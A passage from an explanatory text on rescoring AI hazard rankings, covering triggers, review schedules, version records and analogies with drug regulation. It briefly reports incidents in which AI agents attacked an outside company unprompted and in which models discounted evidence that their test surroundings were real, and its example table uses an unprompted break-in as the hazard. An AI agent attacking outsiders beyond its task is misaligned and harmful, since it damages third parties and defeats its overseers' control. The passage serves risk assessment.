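Fixed dates alone would have left an outdated ranking in use for four months, so a panel also needs triggers for rescoring a hazard. Sensible triggers are a serious incident, a model reaching a test result that the panel named in advance, and a change to a safeguard in the hazard's description. For example, a score that assumed a monitored service is out of date once somebody releases a downloadable model with the same abilities.

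Test results make good triggers only if the panel specifies how to run the test. Astra got its 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and scored 70.3 per cent on the standard one, so a trigger at 80 per cent would have fired only under the adapted setup. ARC-AGI-3 involves no hacking or biology, so a high score isn't direct evidence about any misuse pathway, but it matters for every hazard that an expert scored low on the grounds that agents get lost in unfamiliar surroundings. The organisers can find those scores quickly if they have kept the experts' reasons.

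An incident should change only the estimates it bears on. OpenAI's agents attacked a company without being told to. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Both incidents are reasons to raise the estimated chance that agents attack outsiders during security tests, but they don't show how often agents would do so in ordinary office work, or that such attacks would kill anyone. To avoid overreacting to the news, the panel can issue a provisional score within two weeks and replace it within three months.

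Drug regulators use a slower version of this. Coulson and Caulkins found that temporary bans, which delay a final decision by 12 to 18 months, sometimes allow governments to base that decision on much more research. That delay is too long for frontier AI, since the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores took only eight months.

Triggers mostly push scores up, because a year without an attack doesn't trigger a review. Drug policy has the same bias. In *The 'drug policy ratchet'*, Stevens and Measham argue that governments typically respond to new drugs by increasing sanctions, for political and ideological reasons as well as because of evidence. Nutt said in 2009 that cannabis was the only drug Britain had ever moved to a lower class, and by then Britain had moved it back. Regular reviews are therefore still necessary, perhaps every six months, and at each one somebody should have the job of arguing that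 a hazard's score is too high.

Every new ranking needs a version number and a record of what changed. The estimates in this example are invented.

| Entry | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence up to | 30 November 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
| Hazard | An AI agent breaks into an outside company without being told to | Unchanged |
| Expected cases in the next year | 0.1 | 6 |
| Chance that a case does serious damage | 2% | 2% |
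| Scorers | 20 experts | 18 of the same 20 |
| Weights | Set A | Set A |
| Reason for the change | First version | The break-in at Hugging Face |

A hazard can move up because of new evidence, a new description, different scorers or different weights. Only new evidence suggests that the panel had underestimated the danger. The organisers can separate these causes by changing one at a time. In this case, they would first recalculate version 1.0 using only the scores of the 18 experts who stayed. If the hazard's rank barely moves, the two experts leaving doesn't explain its rise in version 1.1.

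Old versions of the ranking should remain available. If hazards that the panel estimated at 0.1 cases a year keep happening several times a year, its other low estimates probably need raising too.
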